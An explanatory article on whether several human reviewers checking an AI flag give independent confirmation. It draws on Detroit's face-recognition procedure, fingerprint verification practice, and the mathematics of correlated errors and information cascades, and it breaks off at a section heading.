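# Several human reviewers behind one AI flag: independent checks or shared errors

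## What it means to put several people behind an AI flag

Many organisations use software to pick out cases for people to examine. A face recognition program proposes a match for a figure on a security camera, or an image reader marks a shadow on a mammogram. An *AI flag* is an alert, match or score that people must then check. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company behind ChatGPT uses classifiers and other automated tools, alongside human review, to find content that may break its rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and that mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases.

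Flags are sometimes wrong, so organisations often have two or more people examine the same flag before anyone acts on it. This arrangement is a *stacked review*, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for some biometric matches. The case for it rests on the assumption that each person catches what the others miss. Whether they do depends a great deal on whether each reviewer judges the evidence before or after learning what the machine or a colleague concluded.

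Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong confirmation, as when a reviewer declares that two photographs show the same man when they show different men. A *false negative* is a miss, as when a reviewer dismisses a true alert or overlooks a cancer. A rule that two people must confirm a flag guards against false positives. It does not prevent misses and can add to them, since either person can now stop a true alert.

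### One flag, from search to arrest

Detroit's police have an unusually well-documented procedure for face recognition, but they rarely use it. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that they ran nine searches in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The rules come from the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom the police arrested after a false match. They accompany the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

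An investigator sends the department's Crime Intelligence Unit a still image, the incident number and the type of crime. An examiner there fills in a vetting form with the investigator's name and rank, the crime, the pictured person's probable role in it, and the quality of the image. The examiner then runs the image against a state database that includes mug shots. The software returns a gallery of candidates, and the examiner compares the faces.

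If nobody in the gallery fits, the unit tells the investigator that there is no lead. If somebody does, the examiner must "corroborate this lead with at least one other examiner" and with a supervisor, and all three sign. The investigator receives a report with the candidate's photograph, name, date of birth and address, the names of the three people who signed, and a warning in capitals that the result is not a positive identification. To make an arrest, the investigator also needs independent evidence besides the lead and any line-up identification by a witness, and written approval from two commanding officers. Five people have then signed or approved some part of the case, but the examiners and the supervisor judge whether the faces look alike, while the commanding officers judge whether the evidence justifies an arrest.

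In its *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), given to the city's Board of Police Commissioners, the Detroit Police Department lists the same sequence of analyst, second analyst and supervisor. Nothing in it requires the second analyst to search the whole gallery without knowing which face the first one chose. Even without knowing the face, the second analyst can tell that a colleague found a possible match, because only those cases are sent for a second review. The supervisor sees a case only after two people have agreed. When the department shows photographs to a witness, the officer showing them must not know which one is the suspect, to avoid giving hints. The rules do not apply this precaution to the second analyst.

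### Fingerprints as a comparison

Fingerprint examiners have reviewed a machine's output in much the same way for decades. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) turns a mark from a crime scene into a map of small features, such as the points where ridges end or fork, and searches a database for prints with a similar map. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, explain that the system returns a ranked list of candidates and that an examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 by eye. One examiner decides and another verifies the decision. Forensic scientists have argued at length about what the verifier should know, and they can test one another with pairs of prints whose true source is known. The parallel is limited because a person who reviews a fraud score may have little to look at except the score, whereas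 a fingerprint examiner can always go back to the ridges.

Examiners call their procedure ACE-V, after its four steps, which NIST's *Welcome to the latent print examination process map*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out as follows:

1. Analysis. The examiner studies the unknown mark and assesses how much usable detail it holds, allowing for the surface, the method that made the mark visible and any distortion from pressure. A separate analysis of the known print follows.
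2. Comparison. The examiner puts the two side by side and looks for agreement and disagreement in the detail.
3. Evaluation. The examiner weighs what the earlier steps turned up and forms a conclusion.
4. Verification. A second examiner checks the conclusion.

The order of the first two steps matters. A crime-scene mark is often smudged and partial, while the print in the database is usually much clearer. An examiner who sees the clear print too early may work backwards from it and find features in the mark that are not there.

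Agencies differ most over the last step. In some, the verifier knows the first conclusion, while in others the verifier re-examines the prints without knowing it. The Lexicon of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that drafts forensic standards, defines both practices. In *open (non-blind) verification*, the later examiner knows who the earlier one was and has access to that person's decisions, conclusions or observations. In *blind verification*, the later examiner has no knowledge of those decisions, conclusions or observations. The same distinction applies outside forensic science. In an *open second review*, the second reviewer knows the first reviewer's conclusion, and in a *blind second review*, the second reviewer knows neither the conclusion nor the notes.

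In practice, open and blind verification differ in what the verifier receives. Under OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), the open verifier receives the original documentation and conclusion, while the blind verifier should receive only unmarked, unenhanced images of the two prints. This proposal, which preceded the Academy Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022), also asks open verifiers to complete and record their own examination before reading the first examiner's notes, but acknowledges that some laboratories let them skip this. "Open review" can therefore mean either a new examination by someone who knows the first examiner's conclusion or just a reading of the first examiner's work.

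Verification can also be more or less blind. A commenter on another draft from the Academy Standards Board wanted a stricter definition, under which the verifier could neither know the colleague's identity nor guess the conclusion from the fact that verification was taking place. If a laboratory sends only its identifications for verification, for example, every request reveals the conclusion even without stating it. The proposal was rejected as too prescriptive for a definition.

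The National Police of the Netherlands, whose fingerprint database Riemen manages, goes further than most in controlling what examiners see. Only the examiner who first grades the mark knows the context of the case. Another goes through the candidate list, which shows each print with a file number and a similarity score but no name. If that examiner finds a hit, two more each carry out a full analysis, comparison and evaluation, and the software greys out the case in the other examiner's queue. They see the candidate print only after they finish analysing the mark. Examiners do not handle marks from their own region. If the two disagree, the case can go to a third person or a panel, which is called *arbitration*. In the Dutch version, three further examiners work separately and then confer, and if they still disagree, the most conservative opinion stands. Different examiners also repeat searches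 that find nothing, which gives them some chance of catching a miss. In Detroit, by contrast, the second analyst gets involved only when the first has found a candidate.

The table sets out what each reviewer can see under the two written procedures.

| Reviewer | Machine's output | Score | Earlier human conclusion | Colleague's name | Case details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, first examiner | Whole gallery | Not specified | None yet | Investigator's name and rank | Crime and suspected role |
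| Detroit, second examiner | Chosen candidate | Not specified | Known | Not withheld | Not withheld |
| Detroit, supervisor | Chosen candidate | Not specified | Known, from two people | Not withheld | Not withheld |
| Detroit, investigator | One photograph, with a name | No field on the report | Known, from three people | On the report | Full case file |
| Netherlands, examiner of the search results | Candidate list without names | Shown | None yet | None to show | Case number, mark number, submitting unit |
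| Netherlands, each verifying examiner | One candidate print, after analysis of the mark | Not specified | Hidden, though the nomination hints at it | Hidden | Case number |

### What can sway a reviewer

A fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface the mark was on and how the crime-scene team made it visible. The suspect's criminal record has no bearing on whether two prints match, but Gibb and Riemen warn that it can shift an examiner's opinion without the examiner noticing. *Contextual information* means facts like the criminal record, which the judgement does not need but which can sway it. A confession and a colleague's rank are other examples. The verifier is often, but not always, the more senior of the two examiners, and Gibb and Riemen ask how many people would feel bold enough to contradict a highly respected senior colleague. A remark at the handover that the case is easy,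 or that the investigating officer expects a result before lunch, is also contextual information.

The machine also influences reviewers. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. They divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong direction. For people who review flags, automation bias means accepting the machine's output instead of examining the candidate themselves. Hiding reviewers' conclusions from one another does not remove this bias, because they have still seen the same candidate from the same software.

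Even the wording of a flag can bias the person reviewing it. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite the leads that a US ballistics database produces when it links cartridge cases from different incidents. Each lead carries a statement that it "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". This is meant as a caution for detectives, but an examiner can read it as an instruction about which answer to give. Scurich and Albright find it difficult to imagine anything more suggestive.

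*Verification bias* here means the influence of a known earlier conclusion on the person who has to verify it. In medical statistics, the term refers to the error that arises when a study checks only the flagged cases against the truth. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer among the men below it. Suppose a test flags 80 of every 100 cancers. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, the 20 missed cancers go unrecorded and the test appears to find every cancer. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test flags, is therefore overestimated. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly leaves unflagged, is underestimated because healthy people with a negative result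 are also left out of the count, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes. An organisation can have both kinds of bias at once. If it sends only confirmed alerts to a second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's conclusion, that conclusion influences the second reviewer, and nobody learns how many true alerts the first reviewer dismissed.

### Three views of the second reviewer

Many practitioners hold that a competent second person will catch an error even after hearing the first conclusion. CBDIAI's *Verification phase of ACE-V*, an older document from a regional association of identification specialists, states confidently that verification serves to prove the identification. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) is more guarded. It treats peer review as a chance for a competent colleague to question and challenge the work, and says it is unclear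 whether blind verification is more accurate than open verification. The practitioners' position has some merit, because a verifier who has the notes can ask why the first examiner relied on one doubtful ridge ending, while a verifier who has only the images can only agree or disagree. Blind review also takes staff time that a laboratory could spend on other cases. But the argument assumes that the verifier looks afresh, which doesn't happen in laboratories that let verifiers work from the notes alone.

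Scurich and Albright think that in open verification, where the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion, the verifier mostly repeats it. Firearms examiners have no measured threshold for how similar two bullets must be to count as a match, so a person who expects a match can find enough agreement to support one. Scurich and Albright argue that open verification therefore reinforces errors, and that it is worse than ineffective to the extent that it gives the impression that a second examiner reached the same conclusion independently. They would abolish it, but they also say that researchers still need to establish how well blind verification works.

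Others accept that blinding is necessary but expect less from it. Withholding a colleague's answer does not improve the evidence, and two people who look separately at the same smeared mark are missing the same detail. Gibb and Riemen point to close non-matches, prints from different people that share so many features that examiners struggle to tell them apart. A search is more likely to turn one up in a larger database, because the software selects for resemblance. For misses, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* predicts that a blind verifier would catch most but independently repeat the rest. Both views can hold in the same case. The review of the FBI's 2004 misidentification of Brandon Mayfield listed both confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the prints among the causes.

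These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose an examiner wrongly declares a match and passes the prints to two equally skilled colleagues, telling only one of them the conclusion. If catching the error depends on competence, both should object about equally often. If knowing the conclusion overrides a colleague's own judgement, the uninformed colleague should object far more often. If errors come mainly from hard cases, even the uninformed colleague will quite often make the same mistake.

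Probability theory can show what a second confirmation is worth for any assumed overlap between reviewers' errors, but measuring the actual overlap requires knowing the correct answers. Fingerprint tests with known answers make this possible, but *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that the prints tend to be better than those from crime scenes and that the examiners know researchers are testing them. Casework has real marks and real pressure but no known answers, so comparing blind and open review there can show how often colleagues disagree, but not who was right. Breast screening partly solves this problem because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many cancers, including some that the readers missed.

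Laboratory experiments can change one thing at a time, such as whether a person sees the machine's answer before or after forming an opinion, to separate cause from coincidence, though the stakes are often lower than in real work. Recorded failures give the fullest account of how several people came to approve the same false flag. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, because nobody investigates the false flags that reviewers stopped.

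## How much a second confirmation is worth when errors overlap

Suppose an AI system raises 10,000 flags, of which 500 are true and 9,500 are false. Each reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. A single reviewer would confirm 450 true flags and 950 false ones. The reviewer judges 90% of all flags correctly, but only 32% of the 1,400 confirmed flags are true because false flags outnumber true ones 19 to 1.

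Suppose a second reviewer has the same error rates, and the organisation acts only when both confirm a flag. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second confirms 90% of the 450 true flags and 10% of the 950 false ones. That leaves 405 true flags and 95 false ones, so 81% of the flags that both confirm are true. But the pair misses 95 true flags, 45 more than one reviewer would.

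The rise from 32% to 81% depends on *conditional independence*. Two reviewers are conditionally independent if, among the false flags and also among the true ones, one reviewer's error on a flag does not change the chance that the other erred on it. The flags have to be separated by true status first because two good reviewers will give similar answers simply by both being right. In the example, the second reviewer confirms 14% of all flags but 36% of those the first confirmed (500 of 1,400), even though their errors are independent within each group. Similar answers are therefore no proof of shared errors, and measuring shared errors requires knowing which flags were true.

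### When reviewers err on the same flags

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two reviewers' error rates on flags of one kind, and let r be their error correlation. It is 0 if they err together no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they always err together. The probability that both err on the same flag is

p₁p₂ + r · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both reviewers err if their errors are independent, and the remaining term adjusts for overlap. If the two error rates differ, r cannot reach 1, because the reviewer with the higher rate must sometimes err alone. r can also fall slightly below 0 if each reviewer tends to be right where the other is wrong.

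With two error rates of 10% and r = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 that both reviewers err. An error on a false flag is a confirmation, so both reviewers confirm 5.5% of the 9,500 false flags, or 522.5 on average, instead of the 95 expected if their errors were independent. Both wrongly dismiss 5.5% of the 500 true flags, each dismisses another 4.5% alone, and both confirm the remaining 85.5%, or 427.5 flags. Of the 950 flags that both reviewers confirm, 427.5 are true, or 45%.

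Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first 80% of the time and judges independently the rest of the time. Of the 950 false flags that the first reviewer confirmed, the second confirms 80% by copying and another 2% by mistake (10% of the remaining 20%), or 779 in total. Of the 450 true flags, the second confirms 98%, or 441. Among the flags both reviewers confirm, 36% are true, barely better than with one reviewer. When two reviewers have equal error rates, copying at a given rate has the same effect as an error correlation of that size, here 0.8.

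The *likelihood ratio* of the second "yes" is how often the second reviewer confirms true flags divided by how often they confirm false ones, counting only flags the first reviewer has already confirmed. Before any review, the odds that a flag is true are 1 to 19. The first confirmation multiplies them by 9 (90% divided by 10%), giving 9 to 19, which is the 32% above. An independent second confirmation multiplies them by 9 again, giving 81 to 19. At r = 0.5, the second confirmation's multiplier is 95% divided by 55%, or about 1.7, and with 80% copying it is 98% divided by 82%, or about 1.2.

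| Second reviewer | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Share true | Likelihood ratio of second "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 950 | 32% | – |
| Independent | 405 | 95 | 81% | 9 |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 427.5 | 522.5 | 45% | 1.7 |
| Copies 80% of the time | 441 | 779 | 36% | 1.2 |

Even a small overlap in errors substantially weakens a second confirmation. At r = 0.1, the two reviewers both confirm about 180 false flags instead of 95, and the share of jointly confirmed flags that are true drops from 81% to 69%. Independent reviewers rarely make the same mistake, so even a few shared mistakes nearly double the total.

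### Adding more reviewers

An organisation that distrusts two signatures may ask for three or four. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied people or instruments that each estimate the same quantity. They showed that a group whose errors overlap provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent sources. If every pair has the same correlation r, then n reviewers are worth

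n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, in the form that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give for the result. Averaging many estimates cancels the errors that belong to one person and leaves the shared part untouched, so the value of the group has a ceiling of 1/r however many people join it. At r = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than 2. At r = 0.8 the ceiling is 1.25.

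The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no confirmations. At r = 0.5, the two confirmations in the worked example together multiply the odds by about 15.5, as 1.25 independent confirmations would. The practical lesson is still that when errors overlap this much, reducing the overlap helps more than adding confirmations. Similarly, Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Hogarth suggesting that a group adding an expert can gain more from someone who differs from its existing members than from the most accurate candidate.

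Typical values of r are harder to find. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. A correlation between forecasts can overstate the correlation between errors, because good forecasts are similar partly because they track the same outcome.

Researchers have measured error overlap directly in AI models that grade text, because a model can answer thousands of questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent models. Adding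 more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models that chose the better of two answers, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent models.

These figures show that AI reviewers from separate companies can share a large part of their errors even with no contact during the task. The figures do not apply to people, and newer models have replaced several of those Kohli tested.

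### Hard cases

Reviewers' errors overlap because some cases are hard for everyone, reviewers rely on the same information, and one reviewer influences the next. Hiding a colleague's conclusion removes only the last of these causes.

Hard cases alone can make reviewers' errors overlap. Suppose one false flag in ten is a close lookalike, which a reviewer wrongly confirms 55% of the time, and reviewers wrongly confirm only 5% of the other false flags. The average error rate is still 10%. Two reviewers who have never met and who judge each flag separately both confirm 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of the false flags. That is about 309 flags, instead of the 95 expected if their errors were independent, and an error correlation of 0.25. The overlap arises because the first reviewer rejects most of the easy false flags, so lookalikes make up 10% of the false flags that reach the first reviewer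 but 55% of those the first reviewer confirms.

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from software engineering. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running every version and taking a majority vote. They calculated reliability on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

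Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had the same written requirements and instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

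The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements.

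Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing removes the mistakes particular to one person and leaves the shared ones. Stacked review filters cases in a similar way, because the software has already discarded most of the ones that nobody would confuse.

The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the result need not hold for every kind of work. Supporters of the voting method disputed it, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They again found more joint failures than independence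 predicted, 429 compared with about 115.

Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. The average fell from 387 failures per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. When errors are shared, a second opinion is worth less than the independence formula predicts, but it can still be useful.

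### Shared information

Two reviewers can also make the same mistake on an easy case because both have read the same misleading information. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases. Knowing about a previous conviction can push both examiners towards a match. A blind second review does not prevent this unless the organisation also removes the irrelevant facts from both files.

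Reviewers share the knowledge that the AI flagged the case. An organisation can hide the AI's score, but reviewers who see only flagged cases know that each one was flagged.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, worked out what happens when someone counts agreement caused by a shared bias as independent evidence. In their data-labelling setting, a person or a model picks the better of two answers, and later reviewers check the choice without seeing one another's judgements. Suppose the first annotator picks the worse answer because it is longer, and the reviewers also favour long answers. If that bias leads them to endorse the wrong label more than half the time, a supervisor who treats every endorsement as independent will grow more and more certain of the wrong label. At one particular strength of bias, reviewers endorse right and wrong labels equally often, so no number of endorsements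 can help the supervisor tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues prove this for a model in which the bias stays constant throughout a case. In the same model, asking a reviewer to choose a label from scratch instead of checking the existing one can help if the bias affects the two tasks to different degrees. Sending the case to an arbiter may not help, since the arbiter can have the same weakness.

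Reviewers can share a gap in their knowledge too. In a small experiment by Zietsman (2026), four AI models reviewed five short programs, each with one planted error. One program broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis. All four models missed it in all five attempts. Five errors are too few to establish a rate, and two of the models came from the same family. Still, a reviewer who sees only the item cannot notice that it breaks a rule if neither the item nor the reviewer's training contains that rule.

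This source of overlap is difficult to separate from the effect of hard cases. Kohli measured the difficulty of each sentence pair by how much human annotators disagreed about it, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. The rest may come from similar training, or from items that are hard for language models but easy for people.

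### Influence of one reviewer on the next

An open second review adds a source of overlap that separate reviewers do not have. Dror distinguishes two ways influence spreads through a criminal case. In a *bias cascade*, the same biasing fact passes from one person to another, as when an investigator mentions a suspect's criminal record to the fingerprint examiner. In a *bias snowball*, each person influenced adds a conclusion that also influences the next person. For example, a DNA examiner hears that an eyewitness picked out the suspect and reads an ambiguous sample accordingly. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result, and takes them for two separate reasons to expect a match. If a court hears from all three, it counts the eyewitness's identification more than once.

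Dror treats open verification as a bias cascade, because the verifier receives the first examiner's result along with whatever misled the first examiner. In April 2024 an Oregon court accepted a similar argument and barred the prosecution from presenting evidence that another firearms examiner had verified the conclusion, because that examiner already knew the conclusion. Dror explains how influence can build up but does not estimate how often this happens or how strong the effect is.

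Influence can do damage even among people who reason perfectly and have no bias at all. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Applied to a flag that is equally likely to be true or false, with reviewers whose own examinations are right 90% of the time, the sequence runs as follows:

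1. The first reviewer has nothing else to go on and reports what the examination showed. Say that this reviewer confirms.
2. The second reviewer can infer what the first one found. If the second examination also supports the flag, the second reviewer confirms. If it does not, the two findings cancel out, and the second reviewer might as well toss a coin.
3. The third reviewer sees two confirmations. The first certainly reflects a supportive examination and the second probably does. Together they outweigh one examination, so the third reviewer should confirm even if the flag looks false.
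4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have confirmed in any event, and so learns nothing from the third signature. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also confirms, as does everyone after that.

The second reviewer in this sequence confirms 55% of the false flags that the first confirmed (10% by mistake and half of the other 90% by coin toss), as in the table's row for a correlation of 0.5. From the third reviewer on, the group is in an *information cascade*, where each person sensibly ignores their own findings. Each "yes" after the second therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence.

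If each reviewer's own examination is right with probability p, the group settles on the correct answer with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). At p = 0.9 this is about 94%, compared with 90% for one reviewer and 99% for a majority vote of five people who judge separately. The formula assumes that half of all flags are true, which is seldom so in practice, so reviewers in an actual queue would not follow these exact steps. But a verdict given without its reasons can still give the next reviewer good reason to discount what they see.

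In an information cascade, the third reviewer notices that the faces look different but defers anyway, whereas a reviewer with verification bias may never notice the difference because they expect a match. Asking reviewers to be more careful could help them overcome verification bias, but it would not stop a cascade, because deferring is a reasonable response to what the third reviewer knows.

A small difference in accuracy makes the problem worse. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) show that if the first person is even slightly more accurate than the others, the second should always follow the first instead of tossing a coin. If a public signal is slightly more accurate than any individual, even the first person should follow it and ignore their own findings. An AI flag could be such a signal. If reviewers believe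 the software is a little better than they are, all their confirmations may only repeat its output.

The same review describes when cascades do not form. If people pass on their evidence as well as their verdicts, the group eventually reaches the right answer. Cascades also tend not to form if people report finely graded answers, because even a small shift in someone's answer shows others what that person found. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the others from deferring to the most senior judge's vote.

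Blinding prevents both copying and cascades, as long as nothing else reveals the first verdict. How much it helps depends on how much the reviewers' errors still overlap. If the lookalikes described earlier produce a correlation of 0.25, and the second reviewer also copies the first 80% of the time, about 35% of doubly confirmed flags are true. Hiding the first verdict raises this to 57%, still well below the 81% expected if the errors were independent.

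### Both must agree, either suffices, or arbitration

So far both reviewers have had to confirm a flag before anyone acts on it. An organisation could instead act if either confirms, or send disagreements to a third person. The table shows the average number of errors under each rule, assuming the third person errs 10% of the time, independently of the other two.

| Rule | True flags missed, independent errors | False flags confirmed, independent errors | True flags missed, r = 0.5 | False flags confirmed, r = 0.5 |
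|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| Both must agree | 95 | 95 | 72.5 | 522.5 |
| Either suffices | 5 | 1,805 | 27.5 | 1,377.5 |
| Arbitration | 14 | 266 | 32 | 608 |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a flag suits decisions in which a wrong confirmation does the most harm, such as an arrest. Accepting confirmation from either one suits a first screening for cancer, where a miss is worse than an extra test. Overlapping errors bring the results of both rules closer to those of a single reviewer. At r = 0.5, requiring both to confirm stops fewer false flags than it would with independent errors, but also loses fewer true ones. Accepting either confirmation rescues fewer true flags, but also lets in fewer false ones.

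Arbitration reduces both kinds of error, but the third person sees only the cases where the first two disagree. At r = 0.5, the 522.5 false flags that both reviewers confirmed never reach arbitration. The table also overstates the arbiter's accuracy, because people tend to disagree about the hard cases, where a third opinion is more likely to be wrong too. If the arbiter does no better than chance on the disputed flags, the overall error rate is the same as with one reviewer.

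The rules also differ in the work they require. When both reviewers must agree, the second needs to look only at the 1,400 flags that the first confirmed. When either suffices, the second needs to look only at the 8,600 that the first dismissed. In both cases, the second reviewer can infer the first verdict from being given the flag. Arbitration requires two reviews of all 10,000 flags and a third review of 1,800 of them if errors are independent, or 900 at r = 0.5. It takes the most work of the three, but it lets the second reviewer judge each flag without knowing the first verdict.

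### Missed cases and misleading agreement

None of these rules can recover a case the software never flagged. Suppose the software flags 80% of true cases. The 500 true flags then come from 625 true cases, 125 of which never reach a reviewer. If two independent reviewers must both confirm a flag, they find 405 of the 625 cases, or 65%. If one confirmation is enough, they find 495, or 79%, close to the 80% that perfect reviewers would find.

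Someone therefore has to review cases the AI did not flag. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI systems that check medical notes written by other AI systems. Under this recommendation, clinicians would review a random sample of the notes that passed, without knowing the checker's verdict. Arbitration cannot replace this sample, because the checker does not refer problems it fails to detect.

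In the worked example, reviewers who agree more often give less reliable joint confirmations, so managers who lack such a sample would be misled if they relied on agreement rates instead. If the second reviewer examines every flag, the two agree on 82% of flags when they are independent, 91% at r = 0.5, and 96% with 80% copying. Across these three cases, the share of doubly confirmed flags that are true falls from 81% to 45% to 36%.

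Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when errors overlap. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those unanimous answers were right. If nine voters of the same accuracy had voted independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Agreement is especially misleading when true cases are rare, since two people who dismiss everything agree perfectly. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 medical notes, five of which clinicians consider unsafe. A checker passes all five and wrongly flags five safe notes, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, in case everyone made the same mistake. A paired-error audit, which compares two reviewers'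 separate answers on cases with a known truth, can also estimate r.

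## Fingerprint tests with known answers

Fingerprint researchers have run large audits of this kind, in which many examiners work alone on the same pairs of prints. Any two of these examiners resemble a first examiner and a blind verifier, so the researchers can count how often both make the same mistake.

### Examiners who judged the same prints separately

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee called for research into examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult non-matches from searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people. Examiners first saw the mark alone and decided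 whether it was usable. If it was, they saw the known print and chose identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. On average, 23 examiners judged each pair.

In a study by Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. No two examiners made the same error. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded a match. On the sixth, most answered "inconclusive". The researchers conclude that routine blind verification would have detected all six errors.

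Misses were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training.

Ulery and colleagues estimated how many misses would survive a blind second examination. They used the rate of wrong exclusions for all matching pairs, including those with marks that examiners called unusable, which was 5.3%. If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. The rate in the data was 0.85%, three times as high. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 16% of the first one's misses (0.85 divided by 5.3).

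If two examiners have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, then when one errs, the other also errs with probability p + r(1 − p). If p is 5.3% and this probability is 16%, r is 0.11.

A later test produced almost the same value. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. The known prints came from searches of the FBI's current database, which is larger than the earlier test's and returns closer lookalikes. Each examiner received 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching ones, without knowing the proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

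Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs, and other examiners reproduced 15% of those errors, which again gives r = 0.11. Examiners falsely identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs, and nobody reproduced any of those errors. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database raised the rate of false identifications, and suggest that some agencies' precautions may be working.

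A correlation of 0.11 is low, but it triples the number of misses that get past two examiners. Even so, a blind second examiner would repeat only about one miss in six. The second examiner would not necessarily correct the others, and may instead answer inconclusive or call the mark unusable. When the two examiners disagree, the laboratory recovers the match only if somebody resolves the disagreement correctly.

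A second person also catches more missed matches than the first person would by looking again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery's team retested 72 of the 169 examiners after about seven months, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. Examiners repeated 30% of their own misses, about twice the share that a different examiner would have missed. The comparison is rough because the retested group had missed more matches than the others. The team also retested four false identifications, and the examiners repeated none of them.

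### How much weight the zeros can bear

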